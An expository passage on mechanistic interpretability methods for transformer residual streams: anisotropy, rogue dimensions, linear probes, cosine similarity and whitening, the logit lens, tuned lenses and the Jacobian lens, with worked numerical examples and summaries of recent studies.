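If most of a prediction depends on a few plausible tokens, the part of the residual stream tied to it might be small. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, estimated its size in 18 models from six families, with 7 to 120 billion parameters and widths of 2,880 to 8,192. The method divides each hidden state into four perpendicular parts:

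- P lies along the token vector of the model's top prediction.
- D lies along the directions in which hidden states vary most between prompts, after removing P.
- S lies along the next most variable directions.
- F is everything else, which is about 99% of the dimensions or more.

Guda calls the first three parts the prediction interface and measures their size with the participation ratio,

(Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i²,

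where λ_i is the variance along direction i. The ratio equals n if the variance is spread evenly over n directions.

The main prompt set consists of 14 questions, each worded in 16 ways, with a fixed one-word or one-letter answer. On these prompts, D averaged 4.0 effective dimensions across the ten instruction-tuned models and S averaged 10.5. Adding one for P gives a total of 12 to 18, depending on the model, with no clear relation to width. On a second set of 96 story openings, which the models could continue freely, D alone averaged 13.6 dimensions and reached 23.4 in Mixtral. A third set had 84 prompts, including several languages, code and mathematics.

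These numbers describe a collection of prompts, not the size of a channel inside the model. The averages of 14 groups can span at most 13 dimensions, so a small set of questions limits how many dimensions the hidden states can span. In a LessWrong post about the study, Guda accepts that the measurement can't show what happens within a single prediction. Rewording the questions barely changed the result, but adding different questions increased it.

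The participation ratio can also be low when much of the variance is spread across many directions. If one direction has a variance of 100 and 1,000 others have 0.1 each, those 1,000 directions hold half the variance, but the ratio is only about 4. A few rogue dimensions could have the same effect in a real model.

It is also unclear how closely D and S are tied to the next token. Guda orders them by variance, not by how strongly the unembedding responds to them, and both are perpendicular to the predicted token's vector by construction. The study didn't test whether starting from another token's vector, or a random direction, would give the same ordering. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector would typically lie 89° from any single direction and 84° from the space spanned by 40 of them. The angle of 84 to 87° between the predicted token's vector and the main directions of variance may therefore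 be due to chance, though Guda treats it as evidence that models keep the two apart.

Interventions give better evidence that the parts play different roles. Guda applied a fixed rotation within one part at every step of generation, at about 70% of the model's depth. Rotating D changed the first generated token in 64% of prompts, while rotating S changed it in 28%. However, rotating the most variable directions within F had almost the same effect as rotating S, so the boundary of the "interface" doesn't mark a change in function. If the interface included these directions, it would have well over 20 directions in total.

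F as a whole is also essential. Guda shuffled its coordinates and flipped random signs at an early layer, which preserves its length but destroys its direction. On the third prompt set, this left only 6% of the outputs unchanged, while halving the length of F left 39% unchanged. When each generation step instead used F from the previous step, every output diverged by the second token. Such large effects are unsurprising because F covers nearly the whole residual stream, but they show that F is not unused space.

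### Features for later layers and positions

After the final normalisation, the hidden state is only multiplied by W, so a component in an exact null direction of W has no effect. At a middle layer, the same component can still matter, because later layers can convert it into a form that affects the logits, and attention heads at later positions can retrieve it with their own matrices. Training doesn't require those matrices to favour the directions with large singular values in W. Cancedda compared such matrices with the singular directions of the unembedding and found that different model components could read from and write to very different parts of the spectrum, including the dark part.

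A feature that barely affects the logits at one position may therefore still matter to later layers or positions. The logit lens, which applies the unembedding to earlier layers, would give such a feature little weight. The attention sink in LLaMA-2 13B is an extreme case. Predictions at later positions depend on the long dark vector at the first position, but the model removes that vector before predicting the second token, so the final hidden state there shows little trace of it.

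## Reading features from the residual stream

Researchers read hidden states by training probes, comparing vectors by cosine similarity, or applying the unembedding matrix to middle layers. Anisotropy, rogue dimensions and mismatches between layers affect each method differently. For example, the same effect can ruin a cosine comparison without affecting a linear probe.

### What anisotropy cannot hide from a probe

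Multiplying every hidden state by an invertible matrix leaves linearly decodable properties decodable, because a linear probe's weights can change to compensate. Adding a fixed vector to every state also leaves them decodable, because the probe's constant can absorb it. So neither a shared mean nor a coordinate stretched into a rogue dimension prevents a probe from decoding these properties, provided it has enough data and no penalty on its weights.

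For example, suppose hidden states have two coordinates. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5. The second is a rogue coordinate that averages 50 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 5. The class means are (1, 50) and (−1, 50), so their cosine similarity is 2,499/2,501, or about 0.999. Yet a probe that uses only the sign of the first coordinate is right 97.7% of the time, because it fails only when the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction.

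A probe can miss a property because of a penalty on its weights, as described earlier, or because training stops too early. With a squared-error loss, the curvature along each weight is proportional to the mean square of its coordinate, which is 1.25 for the class coordinate and 2,525 for the rogue coordinate. A learning rate low enough to be stable for the rogue coordinate therefore trains the class coordinate's weight about 2,000 times more slowly than necessary. A researcher who stops early could wrongly conclude that the property is absent.

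In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any yes-or-no labels on up to 4,097 hidden states, unless the states are affinely dependent (for example, if three lie on one line). Perfect accuracy on a training set that small is therefore not evidence that the hidden states encode the property.

Cosine similarity has a different weakness. Write each hidden state as (x, r), where r is the rogue coordinate and x holds all the others. If r is positive and much larger than x, then

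cos(h, h′) ≈ 1 − ½‖x/r − x′/r′‖².

A rogue coordinate that hardly varies pushes all cosines towards 1, but the cosines still rank pairs almost as the distance between their other coordinates would, so nearest neighbours change little. They can change completely if the rogue coordinate varies by a large fraction of its own size, or if several rogue coordinates vary separately. A high mean cosine therefore doesn't by itself show that cosine comparisons have failed.

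### Centring, standardising and whitening

Researchers often centre, standardise or whiten hidden states before comparing them. For whitening, which gives every direction a variance of 1 and removes all correlations, Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, multiply the centred states by the matrix

DΛ^(−1/2)Dᵀ,

where the columns of D are the eigenvectors of the hidden states' covariance matrix and Λ holds its eigenvalues.

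The table shows the results of applying these methods to three hidden states from the example. The states in the first pair belong to the same class but differ in the rogue coordinate, while those in the second pair belong to different classes and have the same rogue coordinate.

| Treatment | Cosine of (1,55) and (1,45) | Cosine of (1,55) and (−1,55) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Centring | −0.92 | 0.92 |
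| Standardising | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| Whitening | −0.11 | 0.11 |

Centring makes the comparison worse here. Before centring, the cosine similarity is very slightly higher for two states of the same class than for states of different classes. Subtracting the mean removes the constant 50 but leaves the variation around it, which then determines the result. Standardising gives both coordinates equal weight, but a single class coordinate still cannot outweigh the rogue one. If ten coordinates carried the class difference instead of one, the standardised cosines would be 0.78 for the same class and −0.78 for different classes.

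Whitening matches standardising in this example because the two coordinates are uncorrelated. Suppose the model had a second rogue coordinate that nearly duplicated the first. Standardising would count their shared variation twice, whereas whitening would count it once. But whitening would also scale up the small difference between the two rogue coordinates to a variance of 1, even if that difference were only noise.

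Each method can remove something useful from a comparison. Centring removes whatever the whole sample has in common, so if every text is in French, it removes the component that marks French. At the last layer, it may also remove a bias towards common tokens. Standardising gives a nearly constant coordinate as much weight as one whose wide variation is meaningful. Whitening does the same in every direction and needs far more data. At a width of 4,096, the covariance matrix has 8.4 million separate entries, and it isn't invertible unless the sample contains more than 4,096 states.

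All three methods are invertible as long as every direction has some variance, so they change cosines and distances without changing which properties are linearly decodable. Setting a coordinate to zero is not invertible and can remove a property altogether.

### The effect on real comparisons

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested when cosine similarity fails in practice. The study used 19 models to turn sentences into vectors, scored pairs of sentences with 19 similarity formulas, and compared the scores with the labels in seven datasets. In the nine models where a coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance, the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with the labels by 0.055 on average. In the other ten, the improvement was 0.001.

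Most of the gain didn't depend on picking the best formula after the fact. A formula that uses only the rank order of each vector's coordinates gained 0.053 by itself, because ranking ignores how much larger the largest coordinate is than the rest. GPT-2 gained the most. One coordinate held 41% of its variance, and the mean cosine between random sentences was 0.996.

To test the cause, Parupudi removed the ten directions with the highest variance from each model. In the nine anisotropic models, the correlation for cosine similarity rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the advantage of the alternative formulas shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. In the other models, removing the highest-variance directions lowered the correlation by 0.014, so those directions carried useful information.

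The removal closed only about a third of the gap, leaving cosine in the anisotropic models still far below the 0.602 it reached in the other models. Most of those other models had been trained specifically to give similar sentences similar vectors, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

High cosine similarities do not necessarily produce wrong rankings, as results from Hämmerl and colleagues illustrate. They used XLM-R, a multilingual model, to find the English translation of a sentence by cosine similarity. A single coordinate contributed 0.77 of the mean cosine of 0.92 at layer 8, but setting it to zero raised accuracy only from 50.4% to 53.0%. Zeroing 18 large coordinates raised accuracy to 60.1%, and whitening raised it to 70.0%. The small gain from zeroing the largest coordinate makes sense if that coordinate mostly brought the cosines closer together without changing their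 order.

For a version of the model trained to compare sentences, Hämmerl and colleagues found that whitening raised translation accuracy from 85.2% to 87.4% but slightly lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings in all four tests. They computed the whitening matrix from the test sentences, which isn't possible when a researcher has only a few texts to examine.

Removing large coordinates can also destroy information that the model needs. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) set one coordinate at a time to zero in every layer and measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Zeroing the coordinate whose removal reduced accuracy most in each subject lowered mean accuracy from 73.3% to 22.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 56.5% to 42.0% for Gemma 2 2B. Choosing the worst of thousands of coordinates on 50 questions exaggerates these drops, but chance can't explain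 Qwen3-8B's drop of 51 percentage points.

Some of the large coordinates seem to carry information about the topic. In Gemma 2 2B, the coordinate with the largest average size was largest at the start-of-text marker, but also large on words such as "biology" and "mathematics". Another was large on biological terms such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation". Roh and colleagues describe these coordinates as interpretable detectors, but the examples show only that the values vary with topic, not that each coordinate represents one topic and nothing else. Still, a researcher who discards the largest coordinates before searching for topic features might discard those features too.

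Deleting a coordinate from a copy of the hidden states is much safer than deleting it inside the model, because it changes only the measurement. Deleting it inside the model also disrupts every later layer that relies on the coordinate, so a drop in accuracy isn't enough to identify which information the coordinate held.

### The logit lens

Probes and cosines compare hidden states with labels or with one another. The logit lens, which a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, compares them with the vocabulary. It applies the final normalisation, the unembedding and the softmax to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

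softmax(W · norm(h)).

The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. Skip connections make this a reasonable approximation near the end of the network, where later layers add little. In a middle layer, the method assumes that the hidden state already stores information in the coordinates the unembedding uses. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) names this assumption as the method's main limitation.

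The four-token example shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose a middle layer stores a preference for A as (0,2), and later layers convert this to (2,0) by adding (2,−2). Without normalisation, the logit lens at the middle layer gives B a probability of 0.78, even though the stored preference is for A, because it uses the wrong coordinates. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that failures at middle layers are well documented and that the inventors of the tuned lens attributed them to a rotated basis of this kind.

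Adding the same vector to every token's unembedding vector doesn't change the logit lens's predictions at any layer, just as it doesn't change the model's final prediction. An extreme coordinate in the residual stream can make the lens's predictions less certain through the normalisation, as entropy neurons do to the model's own predictions. The lens gives little weight to information in directions where the unembedding matrix has small singular values.

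Even a clear result from the logit lens needs careful interpretation. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

### Learned lenses

The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and others introduced in 2023, fits a matrix M and a vector b at each layer to match the model's final prediction:

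softmax(W · norm(Mh + b)).

The logit lens is the special case in which M is the identity and b is zero. In the rotated example, the right M turns (0,2) into (2,0), and the tuned lens correctly returns A. With the tuned lens, middle layers can therefore have different coordinates from the final layer, as long as one linear map per layer can translate between them in every context.

The correction can improve the predictions without extracting anything new from the hidden state. In the earlier exclusive-or model, the middle hidden state is (x₁, x₂, −1), and the last layer gives log-odds of 4 if x₁ and x₂ differ and −4 if they don't. The logit lens gives −4 at the middle layer for every text. No linear map can recover the exclusive-or, so the best tuned lens adds b = (0, 0, 1), which makes the log-odds 0 for every text. This reduces the average divergence from the final prediction from 1.93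 to 0.60 nats.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a large model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, when they compared the tuned lens with the logit lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and removing the lens's bias made its predictions almost identical to those of the logit lens. The tuned lens predicted the output better at these layers, but nearly all of the improvement came from the bias, which is the same for every text. The bias may partly supply the preference for common tokens that the model itself adds in later layers.

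The choice of lens affects whether a model's answer appears to be present in an early layer. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models. In two models with 32 billion parameters, the tuned lens ranked the model's final choice first at about 20% of positions from layer 1 onwards, whereas the logit lens almost never did so until the last layers. They conclude that the predictive information is there from the start but isn't aligned with the unembedding.

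That conclusion could hold even if the early layers contain only very simple information. After one layer, a hidden state still depends heavily on the current token, and some tokens have an obvious successor. A linear map can learn that "the" often follows "of" without using the rest of the text. To show that the early layers contain more than this, the lens would have to predict the next token better than a table listing each token's most common successor.

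Lombardo and colleagues also use the learned matrices to study where predictive information lies. At each layer, they take the directions that the correction changes most and measure how far these directions turn from one layer to the next. They find three phases, which cover on average 20%, 59% and 21% of the layers. The middle phase is longer in deeper models, while the other two stay about the same length. Lombardo and colleagues therefore suggest that most of the extra layers choose between candidates the model has already found.

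The matrices may not be unique enough to support this. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained low-rank lenses, in which M is the identity plus a matrix of limited rank. At the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the divergence of a rank-64 lens was within 7% of the full-rank lens's. Cutting the full-rank lens's correction to rank 64 after training raised its divergence by 54%, so that correction was not low-rank. Training had found two quite different matrices that predicted almost equally well. To do so, two matrices only have to agree on the hidden states the model produces, and even there they can differ in ways that don't affect the output.

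Equally accurate lenses can also give different readings of the same hidden state. A lens of rank 384 had nearly the same mean divergence from the final prediction as the full-rank lens (0.539 compared with 0.543), but their top tokens differed at 21% of positions, averaged over layers. A single word read from one learned lens therefore partly reflects how that lens was trained. Comparing several separately trained lenses would show which results are stable.

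Low-rank lenses require little enough compute to be practical for large models. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained 482 of them for Llama 3.3 70B, covering the outputs of attention and feed-forward networks as well as the residual stream. They found that the parts of a model where a behaviour is easiest to see aren't necessarily the parts where an intervention changes it most.

### A lens built from causal effects

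Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find intermediate concepts, not predict the output, so they built a lens without training it on predictions. For each layer ℓ, they computed how a small change in the hidden state would change the final hidden states at the same and later positions, then averaged the result over positions and 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ.

The Jacobian lens applies this d × d matrix in place of the remaining layers:

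softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h)).

If the later layers added nothing, J_ℓ would be the identity and this lens would be identical to the logit lens. In the rotated example, the later layers rotate the hidden state by 90 degrees, so J_ℓ is that rotation and this lens returns A.

Averaging also loses effects that change sign from one context to another, keeping only those that a direction has in most contexts. In the exclusive-or model, raising x₁ raises the log-odds when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, but lowers them when x₁ is −1 and x₂ is 1. These effects cancel in the average, so the Jacobian lens gives the same fixed log-odds of −4 as the logit lens.

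The lenses gave different results on prompts whose answer depends on an unstated step. One prompt required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. The Jacobian lens's top tokens included "color", then "Mars", then "red" from early to late layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers but only meaningless fragments before that. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network, without showing the intermediate step.

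On six sets of such prompts, the Jacobian lens found the known intermediate concept most often and the tuned lens least often, though the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens was small on two of the sets. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's output through most of the network, and the Jacobian lens was worst. Which lens is better therefore depends on whether a researcher wants to know the eventual prediction or the concepts that precede it.

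The Jacobian lens still returns one score per token. It can show "prompt" and "injection" as separate words, but it can't show the concept of a prompt injection or how the concepts in its list relate to one another. It also produced mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack such concepts or store them in a form the lens can't detect.

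Directions tied to the vocabulary also seem to cover only a small part of the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues approximated each hidden state as a sum of a few Jacobian lens vectors, typically up to 25, with positive weights. The best approximation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. That figure depends on how many vectors are allowed, since the full set can reproduce any hidden state exactly.

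### Four claims and their checks

A reading of a hidden state can support four claims, each of which needs different evidence. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a middle layer that separates French texts from English ones.

| Claim | Check | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The property is linearly decodable | Test the probe on new texts and on a control task | The probe does far better on the real labels than on random ones |
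| It lies along a token direction | Repeat the comparison with unrelated tokens and random directions | The match is closer than almost all of these |
| It affects the next token | Change the hidden state along the direction and run the remaining layers | The prediction changes more than after random changes of the same length |
| The model uses it | Exchange the property's value between texts and trace the effect | Behaviour that depends on the property changes as predicted, and other behaviour stays the same |

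A control task gives each word a random label, such as the result of a coin toss, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels mean nothing, so any success comes from memorising words. If a sample contains 3,000 different words and the hidden states mostly identify the current word, a probe with 4,096 weights could learn every random label. High accuracy on the real labels would then mean little unless the probe also worked on words missing from its training data.

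The second claim needs a baseline because every direction, even a random one, has a list of top tokens. With a vocabulary the size of Qwen3.5's and roughly normally distributed logits, the top token's logit for a random direction would be about 4.5 standard deviations above the average. The cosine between a hidden-state direction and a token vector also depends on the choice of coordinates, though their dot product doesn't.

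Differences between the hidden states of randomly paired texts also make a fairer baseline than directions drawn evenly from the whole space. Two directions that both come from subtracting hidden states may share a rogue dimension and have a high cosine for that reason alone. Evenly drawn directions wouldn't share it, so almost any pair of real directions would look unusually similar next to them.

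The log-odds identity is enough for the third claim at the last layer. At a middle layer, the researcher has to run the rest of the model, because no lens can show how a change in one particular text will affect the later layers.

Gurnee and colleagues made this kind of intervention in prompts that asked Claude to think of an item from a category and then name it. When they swapped the "Soccer" Jacobian lens vector with the "Rugby" one, the model answered "Rugby". They also split general representations of such concepts into a part built from 16 Jacobian lens vectors, which held 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Changing the first part brought the new item into the top five outputs in 59% of trials, while equally large changes to the remainder did so in 5%.

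The comparison shows that variance is a poor guide to influence on the output. But Gurnee and colleagues defined the lens vectors by their average effect on the output, so some advantage is unsurprising. The other 93% of the variance may still matter, because the test only measured which word the model named.

An effect on the next token doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction. Adding ε(w_a − w_b) to a final hidden state always raises the log-odds of a over b by ε‖w_a − w_b‖², even if no real text ever moves the hidden state that way. Exchanging values between two real texts at least partly avoids this problem because the model produces each value itself, although the combination may still be unnatural.

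Tracing the effect helps show which path the model uses. After changing the remainder of a concept's representation, Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant lens components at their original values in all later layers. The remaining 5% effect disappeared, which suggests later layers had been converting the concept into the form the lens detects. A missing effect is harder to interpret because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

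A model can also use a property that doesn't appear in a lens. When Claude had to continue a passage in the past tense, it used a suitable verb form, but "past" never appeared among the top tokens of the Jacobian lens. The word did appear when the same passage followed a question about when the events took place, which required Claude to name the tense.

A model can use a property that no linear probe can decode. In the exclusive-or model, neither a probe at the middle layer nor any of the three lenses can decode this property. But copying x₁ and x₂ from a text where they differ into a text where they are equal reverses the last layer's prediction.
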